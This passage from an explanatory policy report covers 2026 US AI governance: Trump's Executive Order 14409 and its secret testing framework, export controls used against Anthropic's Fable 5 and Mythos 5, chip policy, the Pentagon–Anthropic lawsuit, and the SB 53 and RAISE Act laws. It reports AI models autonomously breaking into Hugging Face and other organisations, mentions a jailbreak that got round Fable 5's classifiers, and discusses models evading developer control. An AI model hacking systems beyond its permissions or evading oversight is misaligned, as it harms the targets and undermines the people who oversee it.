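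Voluntary testing spread even though companies no longer had to report to the government. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

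### What Mythos changed

Trump's officials spent 2025 arguing that regulation would hand China the lead in AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That December, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed them to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, and could also combine several flaws into one attack. Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to a small group of technology companies and banks through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

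Fortune (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. Anthropic's caution could not contain the problem for long. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

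Mythos prompted the administration to act within weeks, after years of warnings about superintelligence had not. The danger was misuse by familiar culprits (spies, criminals, hostile states), and the potential victims included every large bank. Agencies for dealing with hackers already existed, although the administration had been shrinking one of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to Michelle Nie in *Noteworthy* (2026), a line-by-line commentary on Trump's order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

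### The order that Trump didn't sign

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, and that some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went further and suggested licensing models in roughly the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

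LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites Politico's anonymous sources, who described three camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, wanted as little interference as possible. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn models like Mythos into weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily. Outside the government, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Everyone except Sacks wanted some version of a remedy that safety researchers had promoted, and the officials among them wanted it because of hackers and foreign powers.

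Under the draft that reached Trump, developers would voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government 90 days before release and give early access to some operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Some companies wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a report carried by The Portland Medium.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him, but cancelled a few hours before. He said the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. Sacks had telephoned him, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies were developing advanced models. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

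A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect an AI catastrophe (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The remark was odd, since the draft dealt with hacking and had Treasury support. Advocates of testing had a security argument by then, but opponents still associated them with the safety movement.

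Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within two weeks, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped, telling the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that the administration could not put off a decision forever. Trump approved a revised text on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day.

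### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence. Trump told agencies to protect government networks and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The testing scheme is in section 3 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works like this:

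1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers signals intelligence) and CISA design classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
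3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Section 3(c) then rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The main change from the May draft was the 30-day window, which Sacks secured. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes him calling it a "game changer" that would let companies comply without delaying releases. Under the order's wording, the window ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which could be weeks before the public gets it, though news reports generally described it as the 30 days before public release.

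Sacks also got the order limited to advanced models, and he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause against licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* also credits Sacks with the voluntary design, since some in the administration wanted a mandatory one. But the May draft was already voluntary, so he can only have defended that design. The clause against licensing gave up little legal power because, as Just Security points out, the administration could not have created a licensing system without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

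Commerce and the intelligence agencies had fought over who should do the testing, and Commerce mostly lost. It now only advises on the scheme, through NIST. The case for the NSA is that CAISI's experts may lack access to classified information about threats, or the advanced hacking skills found in parts of the security establishment. Daniel Remler of CNAS found it a "mystery" that CAISI, with its testing experience, was not at least a joint leader. He also warned that putting an intelligence agency in charge of designating models might send the wrong message to allies considering American technology. The Treasury's prominence also puzzled people in the industry. CSIS attributes it to worry about the banks and to Bessent's own energy on the subject.

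The case for keeping the benchmark secret is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. But James Sanders of CNAS notes that evaluators usually keep only the questions secret and publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption as a precedent. For decades the government published the key length at which its rules applied, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

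Testing what a model can do also has an advantage over counting the operations used to train it, because it measures the danger directly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a benchmark for dangerous ability a sturdier foundation than Biden's order had. But a developer could use Biden's threshold to predict whether its next model would be covered, which it cannot do with a secret threshold.

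### Loss of control is absent

Executive Order 14409 does not mention loss of control, or AI systems that deceive people, resist correction or act on their own. Its stated policy is to protect computer systems against "external threats" and American technology against theft by adversaries. The passage closest to loss of control is in section 4, where Trump tells the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". That passage covers only cases in which a person employs the agent and can be charged.

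Three days later Trump signed a separate memorandum on the use of AI by national security agencies. It requires the systems they adopt to be "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. So the administration did consider control, as a quality that military and intelligence staff should expect from their own tools. The Service describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to protecting AI from external threats.

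Sanders points out that the scheme leaves out two other things that matter to safety researchers. It tests only for cyber ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. It also covers only models that a company plans to release. Companies use their newest models internally too, including for research, and Sanders suggests that the order could encourage more of this.

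Events that summer showed why internal use matters. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other organisations three times, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. These AI systems did serious harm without a hostile user directing them, which is close to what the safety field had warned about. Testing a model's hacking ability is of some use against this danger because it shows how much damage the model could do if it escaped its developer's control, but it doesn't show whether the model would try.

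### OpenAI waits

Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross among the officials responsible and says the halt applied until the order was in force. The site, a small news tracker, reports that the centre had previously carried out more than 40 evaluations. De Mooy also mentions the instruction, but neither she nor the tracker quotes a document, so the claim warrants some caution.

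On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which forced the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

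Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the administration would be "approving access customer by customer". WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives described a simpler routine to reporters, in which the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. The executives could not explain how officials reached their decisions. When the limited preview began on 26 June, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

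The wait lasted just under two weeks. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. CAISI had done the additional testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The security agencies had therefore not fully taken over testing. The scheme the NSA was helping to design did not exist yet, and when the government needed a model tested quickly, it went back to the Commerce Department's specialists.

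### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The next day it showed the document to invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them it would not be published. The benchmark and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the final copy, and have since had to work largely from memory.

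The public therefore knows about the contents only from people who were briefed and talked to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model must be closed-source (available only through its developer), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The last two criteria are not clearly defined. During the 30-day review, the company must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Several officials from different parts of the government review the models. They asked companies to send models as close as possible to the version they would release.

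In another *Scoop*, a source described the definition more bluntly to Axios (2026), saying the government is telling companies "you know what I mean". The article's sources also said the framework has no process for reporting incidents like the Hugging Face break-in to the public.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework. This is a large gap in a policy about misuse, because a developer can cut off a dangerous user of a closed model but cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded. Many of the strongest open models are also Chinese, and an American voluntary scheme has little influence over their makers. The scheme depends on companies that want to be in Washington's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

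People who agree on little else objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not been at the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. Officials had meanwhile told the invited companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

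In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Conner (2026) reported the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*. One of the questions he lists is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The dispute over British testing had made that question urgent a few weeks earlier. By early December 2026, there was still no sign that the framework had been published.

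### Licence or cooperation?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the voluntary system amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together they did. The government now sets the standards a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. The action against Anthropic came ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing, and it showed other companies what might happen to them. OpenAI agreed to its delay two weeks later. Altman called the request "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

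Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to one president holding this power in secret and without a statute. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the Democrats. He offers no evidence of such favouritism in the choice of partners, but De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had access by August under unpublished criteria, so an outsider could not rule it out.

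Critics on the right reach the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Sacks had also predicted such a regime in May, before he helped add a clause against it to the order.

The administration rejects this account. After Axios reported the "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to section 3(c) and described the tests and meetings as voluntary. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reports that the White House science office has also denied overseeing all new models, saying that such oversight would chill free speech and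 innovation. Axios also reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic had to withdraw its models. This supports the administration's position, because fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

The White House is right that no company needs a federal permit to release a model, but its critics have the stronger case about what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request, submitted its customers' names and waited until officials were satisfied, though it said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. It submitted the names within a month of CSIS's June judgment that the order was unlikely to change how companies dealt with the government. Because OpenAI complied, it is unknown what would have happened if it had refused. Still, one delayed release and one forced withdrawal are not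 much evidence of a settled system, and the document that might show whether there is one remains private.

Calling this arrangement a licence may even be too generous, because applicants for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal. De Mooy asks whether a developer could find out what makes a model covered, what happens when the 30 days run out, who gets early access and why, how to challenge a decision, and what officials will tell the public. None of these questions has a published answer. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not prepared or hired experts.

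Ministers praise Britain's testing institute, but companies can refuse its tests. The American scheme is also formally voluntary, though the government buys a great deal of AI, regulates the companies' exports and has shown that it will punish one of them. Conner wants Congress to replace this leverage with a law letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. For now, export controls are the only legal power the administration has used to take a frontier model off the market, and Congress wrote them with goods and technology for foreign buyers in mind.

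## US export controls: from advanced chips to Anthropic's models

Export controls are rules about what a country's companies may sell or disclose to foreigners. American controls first affected AI through hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The policy appealed to China hawks, who wanted to hold back a military rival, and to many AI safety researchers, who wanted governments to be able to see who was building dangerous AI and stop them if necessary. By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration had loosened the limits on chips and used the same body of law against Anthropic, an American company that had campaigned for those limits.

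### Why chips are a point of control

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold. Officials can count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features.

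Safety researchers hoped to use this for more than denying chips to one country. If governments knew where the large clusters of chips were, they would know who could train a frontier model, and could inspect those developers or cut off any that broke the rules. Yonadav Shavit proposed an inspection scheme in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the records. Two rival governments could use such a scheme to verify a treaty without having to trust each other. The "off switch" that MIRI wants would also depend on knowing where the chips are.

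These plans would apply to American developers as well as Chinese ones, since a researcher who fears loss of control has no reason to exempt either. The China hawks' plan did not apply to American developers. The stated purpose of the October 2022 rules was to stop China from using advanced chips to develop weapons, improve military decision-making and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

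Some people had ties to both groups. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He joined Biden's White House in 2021. Saif Khan, who had argued at the same think tank for controls on chipmaking equipment, also joined the Biden administration. This is evidence that the safety movement's money helped pay for the expertise, but not that fear of catastrophe produced the rules. The think tank argued largely on national security grounds, and the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Chinese technology companies such as Huawei.

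### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The 2022 rules covered chips that had both high processing power and fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the data exchange and selling the modified chips to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used them to train a model that startled American investors in January 2025. By then, Commerce had rewritten the test to depend mainly on processing power, and Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to fall below the new limit.

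In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which came closer to what safety researchers wanted. The rule would have let close allies buy chips fairly freely, barred sales to adversaries, and capped sales to all other countries. It also put model weights on the control list for the first time. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The rule would have given American officials information about large computing clusters across much of the world, but it did not restrict developers in the United States. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would stifle innovation and offend dozens of friendly countries.

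In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case. Officials who favoured selling argued that China's developers would otherwise stop depending on American technology and build their own.

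Members of Congress from both parties tried to reverse this. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales, as it can with arms sales. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with customers who rent chips abroad instead of buying them. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House passed it in January 2026 because export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of American technology.

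The safety researchers' influence over chip policy therefore depended on their allies' influence. They lost ground when Nvidia and officials who wanted to sell chips to China prevailed over the security hawks, and over populists such as Steve Bannon, who wanted to cut China off from American technology altogether. The administration treated the chips as a matter of trade and rivalry, and its public reasons had little to do with the risk of an AI catastrophe.

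### Does a lead buy time?

Safety advocates who support chip controls risk intensifying a race between countries, which many of them believe would make catastrophe more likely. A government that cannot buy chips has more reason to regard AI as a military contest and to pay for its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the United States loses its control over the chip supply, and any future treaty would be harder to verify. Efforts to track chips have already caused suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a "back door", which Nvidia denied. An inspection scheme like Shavit's needs both governments to trust the hardware, which is harder when one is using it against the other.

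Supporters of the controls reply that a developer with a year's lead can delay a model for more testing, while one with a competitor a few weeks behind would risk losing its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended chip controls since DeepSeek's success, arguing that they could determine whether China matches the United States in AI at all. DeepSeek's founder has said that the shortage of advanced chips is his company's main problem, so the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat.

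That reply works, though, only if the lead is long enough and whoever holds it uses it for caution. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the common estimate that open models lag the frontier by months as poorly proven, and adds that the gap in hacking ability has narrowed sharply. A few months is enough time for a 30-day government test or for banks to repair their software, but probably not for working out how to control a system smarter than people. And Trump treated the lead over China as a reason to avoid caution when he cited it as his reason for not signing the May draft on testing.

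The case against controls has gaps too. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips years before 2022, nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without the restrictions, and the two governments have kept talking about AI despite them. But a government may be able to regulate AI without winning the race first. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), writing for *Lawfare*, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European states do. On present evidence, chip controls give the United States some time, but there is little sign that the US government is using it as safety researchers hoped.

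### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supported keeping American AI ahead, but it still came into conflict with the American security agencies. This account of the dispute comes mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence staff had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and even offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the department did with Claude.

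In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The second reason is related to the argument about loss of control, though more modest, because it concerns what a machine might do without a person in charge.

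On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", barring it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the second implies that Anthropic is essential to national security.

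Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and accused it of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". A defence supplier's association with the safety movement had become a political liability.

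The law Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the justification in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained about the company's behaviour in the press.

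Much of this would sound familiar to a safety researcher. Michael started from a real problem, that nobody can inspect a large model and confirm how it will behave, but he attributed the danger to the model's maker rather than to the model itself. His remedy was to buy from other companies, whose models are just as opaque. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

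Judge Rita Lin, who had temporarily blocked the designation in March, ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, so it had no means of carrying out the sabotage Michael described. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

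Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the ruling that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On this reasoning, a government has more freedom to distrust a particular developer when people can verify less about AI models.

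The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its work for now. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in November that the court probably would. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. These groups can defend a company's right to criticise the government without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

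### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While that case was in the courts, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking and other dangerous work.

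On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Under the same rules, officials can send one company a letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement, without public consultation. They had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

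Export controls do not fit Anthropic's models well. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights, and it is unclear whether using a model remotely is an export at all. The regulations also do not treat "theoretical or potential access" as a release of technology, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Rozenshtein points out that controlling the weights alone would barely affect ordinary users but would shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem.

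The government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found one in Fable 5. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

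The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, but these results come from a company defending its own product.

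Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also promised to look for and fix security weaknesses, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious use to officials.

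### Alarm, revenge or a show of authority

The simplest explanation for the June order is that officials were frightened. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that they may have had a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, even if the response was disproportionate. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, both of which support this view. But the officials' accounts do not quite match. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites one who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. A better classifier would not harden the government's security, so either the official was describing a broader fear of the model or the administration had not settled on its reasons.

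Others suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth gave them grounds by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government was also reportedly not planning similar controls on comparable models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration's allies denied any link. Revenge alone would not explain why Commerce restored the models within three weeks, or why agencies had been working closely with Anthropic on Mythos since April.

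The administration may also have wanted to establish its authority over new models. According to Fox Business, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. RUSI thinks the government was making a public example of the company. This explanation is compatible with the other two, and the most likely account combines them: officials were alarmed by a real report, and because they already distrusted Anthropic, they resorted to a legal order sooner than they would have with a company they liked. Their treatment of OpenAI is only weak evidence of a double standard, because OpenAI agreed to a request before its launch, while the government and Anthropic still dispute whether Anthropic refused a request after its launch.

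Safety advocates had long wanted governments to be able to take a dangerous model off the market, and Anthropic supports giving them that power by statute, with a fair and transparent process, in its statement. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the dangers he wanted them to examine: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government used a law about foreigners to act on the danger of cyberattacks. In return for lifting the order, it obtained promises from Anthropic about jailbreaks, malicious users and security testing, but no specific commitment on loss of control.

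## California and New York: from liability to disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user among the possible causes of a catastrophe, while Trump's order on testing does not mention loss of control. Both laws grew out of California's SB 1047, a failed bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The later laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

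### The bills compared

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The table therefore gives two versions of the New York law. The table's entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the bill that replaced it, *S. 8828* (2026).

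| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million, plus smaller models trained on such a model's output for over $5 million | As SB 53 |
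| Duties before release | Safety protocol before training; tests and safeguards before release; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Safety protocol and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | As SB 53, but the framework must describe measures "in detail" |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | None | None | None |
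| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general can sue for damages | For missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents and breaking one's own framework | For unsafe release and other breaches; only the attorney general can sue | As SB 53; only the attorney general can sue |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outsider, from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
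| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | No provision | No provision |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the size of the model. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have paid $100 million for a first violation that hurt someone. SB 53's largest penalty amounts to at most 0.2 per cent of a liable company's yearly revenue.

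SB 53 also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and nobody was hurt, as happened to Hugging Face in 2026, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made catastrophe more likely, or if the damage had reached the scale of a catastrophe. The law sets that scale at more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage.

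Unlike the federal testing scheme, SB 53 also covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must assess the risks from these models, including the risk that a model evades their oversight, and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

### Who wanted SB 1047

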